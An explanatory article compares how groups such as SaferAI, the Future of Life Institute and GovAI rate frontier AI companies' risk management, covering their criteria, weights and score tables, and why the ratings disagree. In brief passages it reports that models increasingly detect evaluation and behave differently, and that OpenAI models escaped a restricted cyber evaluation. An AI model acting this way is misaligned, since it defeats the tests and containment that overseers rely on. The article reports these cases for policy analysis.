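# Why AI companies' risk handling is hard to rate, and what a rating should measure

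## What does it mean to rate how an AI company handles risk?

A rating of an AI company's risk management is a published score or grade for how well the company keeps potential harm from its systems within acceptable bounds. The rated companies build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. The risks are mostly severe, such as AI systems helping people with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or escaping their developers' control. A rater is the organization that collects the evidence and assigns the score.

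In October 2024, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, released its first grades for six AI companies. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, wanted to develop a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk. Campos presented the ratings as a stopgap until governments made their own assessments. Several groups now publish ratings, but they have not settled on a standard, partly because "handling risk" covers many different activities.

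### One risk, followed through four steps

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management as what an organisation does to eliminate a risk or reduce its likelihood and severity to an acceptable level. It divides the work into five stages, following the general standard ISO 31000, and leaves out governance to keep its scope manageable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses four steps: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same four. Including governance is better for rating a company, because a company can do all the technical work and still fail if nobody has the authority to act on the results.

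Take the risk that criminals use a company's model to break into a large corporate network.

The company first has to identify the risk and work out how it could come about. Campos and colleagues ask for a review of the dangers already known to researchers, and for open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of things to look for. They also ask for risk modelling, which breaks the path from model to harm into separate steps. For example, attackers find a vulnerability with the model's help, write code to exploit it, break in, and demand a ransom. Meta has published a scenario of this kind, in which a fully automated attack breaks into a corporate network whose owner has installed every patch and requires multi-factor authentication (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

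Next, in the analysis step, the company estimates how likely and how damaging such an attack would be. It compares the estimate with its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, stated as a likelihood and a severity. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025, no AI developer had set a tolerance in this form. They point out that a company without a stated tolerance still has an implicit one, which depends on the safeguards it chooses, but most outsiders cannot infer it from them.

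Nobody can observe the probability of a future attack, so the company needs measurable stand-ins. Campos and colleagues pair a key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skill, with a key control indicator, such as how often users get past the model's safeguards. In an example they label fictional, the company must maintain "security level 3" if its model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Security level 3 is a grade of protection against theft of the model, and the aim is to keep the yearly chance of about $500 million in damage under 1%.

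Any two of tolerance, danger and protection determine the third. As an invented example, suppose that fifty criminal groups a year attempt an attack of that size, and that the model's help raises each group's chance of success by 4 in 10,000. Without safeguards, the model adds roughly 2% a year to the risk of such an attack. If the tolerance is 1%, the safeguards must deny the help to at least half of the groups. If a stronger model doubles the help, the added risk is about 4%, and the safeguards must stop at least three groups in four. In general, for an unprotected risk R and a lower tolerance T, the safeguards must stop at least 1 − T/R of the misuse.

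Although the arithmetic is easy, R is hard to estimate. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts. A survey might ask which hacking task a model would have to manage before a cybercrime group's chance of planting malware in an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues concede that it is still hard to firmly link test scores to real risks.

Treatment means putting protections in place and checking that they keep working. To guard against the cyberattack, the company can secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, filter what users ask and what the model returns, and check who its customers are. The company needs to repeat all of this after release, because attackers build better tools around a model even when the model stays the same. If the protections cannot reach the required level, Campos and colleagues say the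 company should pause development.

Governance determines who does these things and who checks them. A named senior manager is responsible for the cyber risk. A chief risk officer, who does not make the risk decisions, challenges that manager's judgement. The board oversees both, and auditors test whether the arrangement works. If the hacking test result exceeds the threshold two days before a launch, a company with sound governance already knows who can stop the launch, and that person does not lose a bonus for doing so.

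### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Much of what outsiders know about these four steps comes from companies' safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines these as risk management policies that outline how companies intend to keep the risks of frontier AI at an acceptable level. There is no universal standard for "acceptable", so each developer picks its own. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

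Most frameworks work mainly through if-then commitments, which are promises to respond in a set way once a model reaches a given level of capability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, has two such levels for cybersecurity. "High" covers models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls for them. "Critical" covers models that could open unprecedented routes to such harm. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard.

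By its own account in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework followed that September. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the British government encouraged companies to publish their policies before the AI summit it hosted in November 2023. The larger push came at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish a safety framework by the summit in France the following February.

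The signatories agreed to assess risks across a system's life, set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and explain how they would stay below them. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to assign responsibilities internally and to be open with the public about what they had done. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, takes advice on them from governments "as appropriate", and may withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosing it would do disproportionate harm. The definitions at the end do help a rater, because they specify that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds.

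When Alaga and colleagues wrote in September 2024, four companies had published a framework. By December 2025 METR counted twelve, and four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. Some signatories missed the deadline, and Stelling and colleagues name Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among those that had still published nothing at the time of their assessment. Even so, the Seoul commitments gave raters roughly the same kind of document from a dozen companies, which they had lacked before. The day the commitments were announced, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that they would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The frameworks have since acquired some legal weight in California and the European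 Union.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the frameworks as a mainstream signal of responsible risk management. A company can send that signal without managing risk responsibly.

### Commitments, practices and outcomes

A rating of how an AI company handles risk can assess its commitments (what it says it will do), its practices (what it does), or the outcomes (what happens as a result). A company may get a different grade on each.

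Larkmoor, an invented company, has an excellent written safety framework. The company states a numerical tolerance for cyber risk and promises to test every model for hacking skill before release and to hold back any model whose safeguards fall short. Over the next year it releases two models. It finishes the hacking tests on one of them three weeks after launch, and it switches off the misuse filter for a large customer who complained about false alarms. No serious attack comes to light.

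A rater who grades commitments gives Larkmoor a high mark, while one who grades practices gives it a low mark, if they manage to learn about the filter. A rater who counts disasters also gives it a high mark, though perhaps only because the criminals preferred a competitor's model that year. A single year without a disaster does little to distinguish a safer company from a riskier one, because a company with a 1% yearly risk of disaster avoids one 99 times in 100, and a company with a 5% risk still avoids one 95 times in 100.

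AI companies do not always do what their frameworks promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the customary summary of a model's training and test results, after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. They also note that a company with careful internal practices but a thin public document may get a worse grade than it deserves. Because they score frameworks at face value, they cannot distinguish these cases, and they doubt that any outsider can without independent auditing.

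Alaga and colleagues make a similar separation in their proposed rubric. They ask whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether third parties can confirm either point. The rubric does not grade outcomes separately, which was reasonable in 2024 because the frameworks were at most a year old.

### Rating a company is not testing a model

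A model test shows what one model can do under particular conditions. For example, evaluators might give it a fixed set of hacking problems and count how many it solves, or a red team might spend a week trying to get it to write malware. A company rating assesses whether the company would run such a test, whether it would believe a bad result, and what it would do next.

People easily confuse rating how a company handles risk with testing its models. Chow's article on SaferAI's ratings carries a correction because the original version misstated how SaferAI had graded the companies. SaferAI's researchers had assessed the companies' red-teaming procedures but had done no red-teaming themselves.

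Test results still belong in a rating, but they are limited evidence of how well a company handles risk. A careless company may pass every test of dangerous capability because its current model is too weak to be dangerous, and its next model may be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and that a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low. A rater therefore has reason to ask how hard the company looked for problems, as well as what it found.

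### How a score is put together

Raters break the question into criteria, which are individual items they score, such as "the company tests for hacking skill before every release". Related criteria form a domain, such as governance or risk treatment. Each criterion or domain has a weight, which is its share of the total score. SaferAI's later assessment has 65 criteria in four equally weighted domains.

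The weight given to each domain can decide the result of a rating. Suppose a rating has only two domains, governance and treatment, and Larkmoor scores 80 out of 100 for governance and 20 for treatment. With equal weights, its total is 50. If treatment carries three quarters of the weight, the total drops to 35 on the same evidence.

A rating is valid to the degree that it measures what it claims to measure, and reliable to the degree that different graders, given the same evidence, reach the same score. A rating can have one quality without the other. For example, a rating based on the number of pages in each company's framework would be perfectly reliable, because every grader would get the same count, but it would not be valid, because page count doesn't measure how well a company handles risk.

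Real ratings have trouble with both validity and reliability. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they can check whether a company describes a process, but not whether the process is any good. A company could earn points for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch anything, which is a problem of validity. Graders must also tell "partially addressed" (25%) from "moderately addressed" (50%), and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people will sometimes score the same passage differently, which is a problem of reliability. They reduced it by having several researchers review every score and by publishing the reasons for the scores.

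### Who would use a rating

Regulators need to know whether a company meets a requirement, which a ranking of companies does not show. What they have to assess also depends on the law. Alaga and colleagues distinguish rules that prescribe a specific framework, where the regulator checks compliance item by item, from rules that require only acceptable risk, where the regulator has to judge whether the company's framework would achieve it. In both cases, the regulator must be able to defend its findings if the company challenges them.

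An insurer wants to know what to charge. If Larkmoor's true chance of causing a $500 million loss is 1% a year, covering that loss costs $5 million a year on average, before the insurer's expenses and profit. At 3%, it costs $15 million. A grade of B is of little use to the insurer unless somebody has shown how often B-rated companies cause losses and how large those losses are. Insurers therefore care about outcomes more than anyone else on this list, and evidence on outcomes is the hardest to get.

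Stelling and colleagues observe that businesses that buy access to a model and build products on it can inherit operational and liability risks from the developer. These businesses need detail on the risks that affect their own use. A bank that gives its programmers an AI coding assistant has good reason to ask about cyber safeguards and stolen credentials, and can mostly leave scrutiny of the developer's biosecurity work to others. It also needs prompt notice when a safeguard changes, which an annual grade will not provide.

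Some staff know far more about practice inside the company than any rater does. They are less likely to know how their employer compares with others, or whether a concern they raise will reach the board intact. The criteria useful to them are those on internal reporting and protection from retaliation. Their interest in ratings also gives ratings some influence over companies, since Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation particularly when their reputation affects hiring.

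Most people cannot judge a safety framework for themselves, and Alaga and colleagues warn of "safety washing", in which companies exaggerate how good their frameworks are. A short verdict in plain language helps, provided it includes an absolute judgement, because people cannot learn from a ranking alone whether the best-ranked company is safe enough. They need to know this even if they have never used a company's products, since they can still lose their savings or their electricity in a cyberattack that its model made possible.

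## How do the existing ratings arrive at a score?

Raters turn evidence into a score either by asking experts to grade it or by scoring many small criteria and combining the results with a formula. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the main example of expert grading, and SaferAI's ratings are the main example of using a formula. Other groups rate a narrower subject or fewer companies, and one has proposed a rubric without applying it.

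### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its first index in November 2024. The fourth and most recent edition, Summer 2026, came out in July. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; the Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek; and the French company Mistral. The institute chose them partly from Arena, a public leaderboard of model capability, and partly to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no top-ten model at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily.

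Staff collect evidence on 37 criteria, which they call indicators, in six domains:

- Risk Assessment has six criteria on the testing companies have really done. One is whether a company ran human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm.
- Current Harms has nine. Four are results on public safety benchmarks, and the others include user privacy, serious incidents and military use.
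- Safety Frameworks has four, which match SaferAI's four domains of risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.
- Existential Safety has four, on how a company would keep control of systems that equal or exceed human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability has four, and three of those are about whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing has ten. A company does better here if it answered the institute's own survey, or if it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

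The overall grade therefore mixes commitments, practices and outcomes, along with some of the positions a company takes in public.

Most of the evidence comes from public sources such as model cards, research papers, policy documents and news reports. To fill the gaps, the institute sent all nine companies a 35-question survey in April 2026. Nearly half of the questions are about whistleblowing, and others ask whether outside testers have financial ties to the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect later events such as the escape of OpenAI models from a restricted cyber evaluation, which eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) mentions.

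Seven outside experts then read the evidence. They include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each expert grades only the domains that fit their expertise, and gives every company one letter grade per domain. The instructions define the grades by an absolute standard, so all the companies could earn an A or all could fail. The reviewers also get summaries of Chinese regulation, the EU's Code of Practice and American state laws. They may use these as context but don't have to grade companies against them.

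The Future of Life Institute sets no weights for the criteria inside a domain, so a reviewer who thinks one criterion matters far more than the others can grade accordingly. For example, Meta got a D+ for governance even though the reviewers thought its whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality. They marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. Under fixed weights, the policy would have kept its share of the points regardless of how Meta treated its critics.

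Reviewers also used this discretion to give credit that a strict reading of the domain would not have allowed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, yet each received a D- for Safety Frameworks, partly because reviewers credited them with dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also have no framework, received an F.

The institute turns letter grades into a total score by averaging twice. It converts each letter to a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. Then it averages the six domain scores. For example, if three reviewers give a company a B, a C and a D for governance, the domain score is (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2, which is a C, and this counts for one sixth of the total.

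The domains count equally but contain different numbers of criteria, so individual criteria carry different weights. If a reviewer weighted all the criteria within a domain equally, each Safety Frameworks criterion would make up about 4.2% of the total and each Information Sharing criterion about 1.7%.

These are the results for Summer 2026:

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
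|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
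| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential Safety is the weakest domain, and its best grade is a D+. The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy", and that they did better than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. In Risk Assessment, no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models the institute examined, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of their safety tests.

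The finding that received the most attention was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with it.

The numerical scores are more informative than the letters. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the two latest editions, but its score fell by only 0.03. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave it 2.31, just above the C+ boundary of 2.3. Scores fell much more for xAI, from 1.17 to 0.65, and DeepSeek, from 1.02 to 0.47.

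A company's total score can also stay almost the same while its grades in individual areas change. Anthropic's score went from 2.67 to 2.66, but its grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+ and its grade for governance rose from B- to B. Some changes like these may come from how the institute rates companies, since it added a reviewer to the panel and two criteria (serious incidents and military use) to Current Harms. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot separate these effects from changes at the company, or tell whether a C means that all the reviewers gave a C or that they disagreed widely.

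According to Axios, Mistral objected that the approach penalises open models, which anyone can download. The objection has some merit, because one criterion in Current Harms is whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training), and a company can hardly guarantee this once it has released the weights. But Mistral failed five of the six domains, and raising its F in Current Harms to a B would add at most half a point to its total and bring it to a D-. Mistral could also have published a safety framework or answered the survey without closing its models.

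### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI rates companies by scoring their documents. For its first ratings, in 2024, it used everything a company had made public, including research papers and model cards. In the later study, Stelling and colleagues used only the safety frameworks, because they wanted to score lasting commitments and a paper or model card may describe something a company did once and then abandoned. They also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish more.

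Because of this choice, the study scores only the twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. Cohere came last with a thin framework, while Mistral has no score because it published none.

The researchers score each framework on 65 criteria, using a scale with seven steps:

- 0%: the framework does not mention the practice
- 10%: a bare acknowledgement
- 25%: partial coverage with few details
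- 50%: a structured approach with important gaps
- 75%: substantial detail with minor gaps
- 90%: excellent and comprehensive coverage
- 100%: the highest possible standard

The steps are closer together at the ends because the researchers think the difference between nothing and almost nothing should be measured more precisely than differences in the middle. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

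One criterion is that a company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. Anthropic scored 75% because it was the only company to describe a similar position in detail. G42 (an AI company from the United Arab Emirates), Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role without describing it and scored 25%. The median company scored 0%.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a score sheet from SaferAI's July 2025 round, lists the weights for the risk officer criterion. The criterion counts for 17% of a group of criteria called "advisory and challenge", the group for 20% of the risk governance domain, and the domain for 25% of the total. The criterion therefore makes up 0.85% of the total (0.17 × 0.20 × 0.25), and Anthropic's 75% on it adds about 0.6 percentage points to its overall score.

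The other groups work the same way. The decision-making group has four criteria of equal weight. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 25% on naming an owner for each key risk, 0% on having a risk committee of managers, 75% on its rules for go/no-go decisions, and 75% on its procedures for escalating incidents, for a mean of 44%. Anthropic lost a quarter of the available points because it had no such committee, but it could make up for that with its scores on the other three criteria.

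Some of the weights make high scores very hard to reach. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the risk tolerance group has separate criteria for stating a tolerance in words, partly in numbers, and fully in numbers. These three criteria make up 80% of the group score, and the process of setting the tolerance makes up the other 20%. Meta scored 90% for its verbal statement and 0% on the group's other criteria, so its group score was 24%. A company with a perfect verbal statement but no numbers and no process could score at most about 27%.

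In the later study, every company scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. xAI had scored 57% on this group of criteria in July 2025, well ahead of the four other companies on that sheet. In August 2025, xAI published a final framework without the specific capability thresholds in its draft, which may explain part of the fall in its score. A change in SaferAI's wording may explain another part. The criterion on the 2025 sheet is a verbal tolerance for "most" risks, while Stelling and colleagues require one for "all" risks, even though they describe their method as fixed over time.

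The researchers also mark companies down for discretionary wording, so a company that writes "we may consider" a pause scores lower than one that writes "we will". They do this because a framework is supposed to settle decisions before a risk appears, so that others can examine them. They accept that vague wording may be a practical response to technical uncertainty, so on some criteria they give credit to companies that let third parties audit what they do. On other criteria, a company can score well in either of two ways, for example by running a thorough evaluation itself or by paying an outside group to run one.

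These are the results:

| Company | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Risk identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
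| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

Readers should treat G42's third place with some caution, because SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

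The twelve companies did worst on looking for risks nobody has identified yet, all scoring between 0% and 10%. These scores had barely changed since July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) showed 3% for OpenAI and 0% for the other four companies. Seven of the twelve also scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

The "peer ceiling" in the last row is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. The researchers calculate it by combining the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. With only two equally weighted criteria, if one company scored 75% and 10% and another scored 10% and 50%, their totals would be 42.5% and 30%, but the peer ceiling would be 62.5%.

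The real ceiling of 54%, which combines the best of twelve scores on each criterion, is three times the median. The researchers conclude that companies could improve a lot just by adopting what their competitors already promise. This is a good argument against a company that calls a particular commitment impossible. It is weaker evidence that one company could adopt all these commitments together, because none has done so. The ceiling is also likely somewhat too high, since choosing the best scores tends to favor cases where the graders were generous.

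Even this imaginary company would score only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation. The low scores in that domain are therefore partly due to a standard that no company comes close to meeting. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and the researchers call the standard aspirational.

The scores are also getting old. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's most recent update to July 2026, after the assessment behind these figures closed.

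The two ratings are also not fully independent. The institute uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, though its own reviewers decide the grades. If both raters give a company a poor mark for its framework, they may be relying on the same reading of the same document.

### The GovAI rubric

In 2024, before either of these assessments, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed their rubric for grading safety frameworks. It has seven criteria in three groups:

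- Effectiveness (would the framework work?) covers credibility and robustness.
- Adherence (will the company follow it?) covers feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which means that the people responsible have the resources and independence they need.
- Assurance (can outsiders check?) covers transparency and external scrutiny.

The criteria break down into 21 indicators. Under robustness, for example, graders would check whether the company leaves a safety margin below its danger thresholds and has backup measures in case one safeguard fails. Each criterion gets its own grade, from A for a gold standard to F for a substandard framework.

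The rubric comes with three suggested ways of using it. In a survey, experts would grade a framework independently. In a Delphi study, they would grade it, read one another's reasons, and grade it again. In an audit, someone with access to the company's internal information would grade it. The AI Safety Index is closest to the survey, although its reviewers grade much more than frameworks.

GovAI's researchers did not grade any real company, so their work doesn't show how often graders would agree. Stelling and colleagues object that a criterion such as robustness names an important property but doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it. SaferAI's narrower criteria avoid that problem, because two graders can more easily agree on whether a document mentions a risk officer than on whether a framework is robust. But GovAI's rubric lets a grader conclude that a company's risk officer is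 useless, which SaferAI's method does not allow if the document describes the post well.

### AI Lab Watch, Stanford and Berkeley

AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, scores companies on what they do to avert catastrophic risks, including their research and testing as well as their written policies. It gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. SaferAI also gave Google DeepMind 20% but put Meta slightly ahead. The matching 20% scores are a coincidence, since the two percentages measure different things. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025. The institute still uses his list of companies' safety research in the Existential Safety domain of its AI Safety Index, and its staff add newer research.

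The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only what companies disclose about their main models. The original 2023 edition had 100 yes-or-no criteria worth one point each. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produced the third edition in 2025. Its criteria cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, the model's properties, and what happens after release. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

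The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes this as a decline in transparency, though part of the fall may come from changes to the index. In 2025, the researchers added new criteria and assessed several companies for the first time, including xAI, whose score of 14 lowered the average.

A high score on this index does not mean a company handles risk well, because a company could disclose that it did no safety testing. Exame also reports that companies with open models were not necessarily more transparent, and that DeepSeek and Meta were among the low scorers. Assessing Mistral's complaint about the AI Safety Index therefore requires distinguishing between releasing a model's weights and explaining how the company made and tested the model.

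Researchers at UC Berkeley start from a set of good practices they wrote for identifying, analysing and reducing the risks of general-purpose AI, as they explain in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* They tried the set out on four models from 2023: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) updates the set.

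In April 2026 a Berkeley assessment compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with high-priority practices of this kind. eWeek reports that the four followed the practices to varying degrees, and that the assessment called for better documentation and controls, particularly in risk assessment and in managing models after release. Such a comparison can be more useful to a company's own risk staff than a letter grade, because they can see which practice to work on next, but it is harder to use for comparing companies at a glance.

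### The ratings side by side

| Rating | What it rates | Evidence | Weights | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Safety practices, policies, harms and public positions of nine companies | Public material and a survey that five companies answered | Reviewers decide within each domain; the six domains count equally | A+ to F, with a score from 4.3 to 0 |
| SaferAI's study of frameworks | Written commitments of twelve companies | Published safety frameworks only | Fixed weights for 65 criteria; the four domains count equally | 0% to 100%, in seven steps per criterion |
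| GovAI rubric | Effectiveness, adherence and assurance of a safety framework | Depends on the method: survey, Delphi study or audit | Seven criteria, each with its own grade | A to F; not yet applied by its creators |
| AI Lab Watch | Efforts to avert catastrophic risks | Public information, last updated in September 2025 | Set by the site's author | 0% to 100% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | What companies disclose about their main models | Company disclosures | One point per criterion in the original design | 0 to 100 points |
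| UC Berkeley assessment, April 2026 | How far four companies follow recommended risk management practices | Company documentation | A comparison practice by practice | Degrees of alignment |

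## Why do raters disagree about the same company?

SaferAI rated Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index also rated Google DeepMind well above Meta.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater counted. SaferAI graded only the commitments in the companies' frameworks. Meta describes how each catastrophe it wants to prevent could happen, and promises to design new tests when experts identify new threats. Google DeepMind leaves itself more discretion. It wrote in the second version of its framework that it would update its safety cases (arguments that a model is safe enough) through red-teaming and new threat models. It wrote in the third version only that it "may" update them "if deemed necessary", and SaferAI lowered its score.

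The other two raters also count things like safety research and model testing, where Google DeepMind has a stronger record. The grades in the AI Safety Index support this explanation. The companies are one step apart in Safety Frameworks (C and C-) and Governance & Accountability (C- and D+), the two domains closest to what SaferAI grades, and two to four steps apart in the other four domains.

Meta's lead in SaferAI's study is also too small to mean much. Going by the domain scores, it is about 0.75 percentage points. An average criterion makes up 1/65 of the total, so raising a company from 25% to 50% on one criterion adds about 0.4 points. Two such increases for Google DeepMind would erase the lead, and so would giving risk treatment a third of the total weight instead of a quarter. SaferAI in effect rated the two companies about equal, while the other two raters found a wide gap.

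### What a study of sustainability ratings found

Investors have had a similar problem for years with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which grade companies on matters such as pollution, labour practices and the independence of the board. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One agency could place a company in the top tenth while another rated it below average.

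The researchers divide the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope: the agencies count different things. For example, one includes lobbying and another does not.
- Measurement: the agencies count the same thing but assess it differently. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from workers.
- Weight: the agencies disagree about how much each thing should matter.

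To separate these parts, the researchers first sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water or product safety, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then used regression to estimate how much weight each agency gave to each category. The estimated weights explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in an agency's ratings, so the method reproduced the ratings quite accurately.

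Next, they compared the agencies in pairs. They attributed differences to scope when only one agency covered a category. For categories both covered, they applied the same weights to both agencies' scores and attributed any difference that persisted to measurement. They attributed the rest of the disagreement to weight. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

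Weight's share stayed small when the researchers changed their method, but the split between scope and measurement was less stable. Under an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement. The split also varied a lot between pairs of ratings. Scope accounted for 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, two ratings from the same provider, probably because they drew on very similar data.

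Two ratings can also match by accident. Suppose raters A and B both grade Larkmoor, the invented company from earlier. A gives it 60 for testing and 40 for governance, for an average of 50. B gives it 30 for testing, because B thinks the tests were poor, 40 for governance, and 80 for published research, which A doesn't count. B's average is also 50. A reader who saw only the averages couldn't tell that the raters disagree about both scope and measurement.

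Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, vary far less between agencies. Berg and colleagues put the correlation at 99%, an illustrative figure calculated from data published in 1998 by converting letter grades to numbers. They attribute the contrast to credit agencies estimating something fairly clear, the probability of default, and working from financial reports whose standards have converged over a century. ESG agencies and AI raters have neither advantage.

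### How far the comparison holds for AI ratings

There are still too few AI companies to repeat this calculation. SaferAI's study and the latest AI Safety Index have only five companies in common. Their overall scores for those five have a correlation of about 0.87, which is higher than for any pair of ESG agencies. This is weak evidence that AI raters agree more than ESG agencies do, because one changed score among five can move the correlation a lot, and the index relies on SaferAI's evidence in one of its six domains.

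Differences in scope probably explain a larger share of the disagreement among AI raters than among ESG agencies. SaferAI reads one document per company, while the Future of Life Institute also counts benchmark results, military contracts and public statements.

Even one rater's scores can be inconsistent over time if the rater changes which documents it considers. SaferAI considered all public documents in 2024 but later considered only companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give the example of open-ended red-teaming that Anthropic described in a 2022 research paper. SaferAI could give credit for the paper under its 2024 rules, but under the later rules it gives none unless the practice also appears in Anthropic's framework. A company's score could therefore fall between the two ratings even if the company changed nothing, so the two sets of scores can't be read as a trend.

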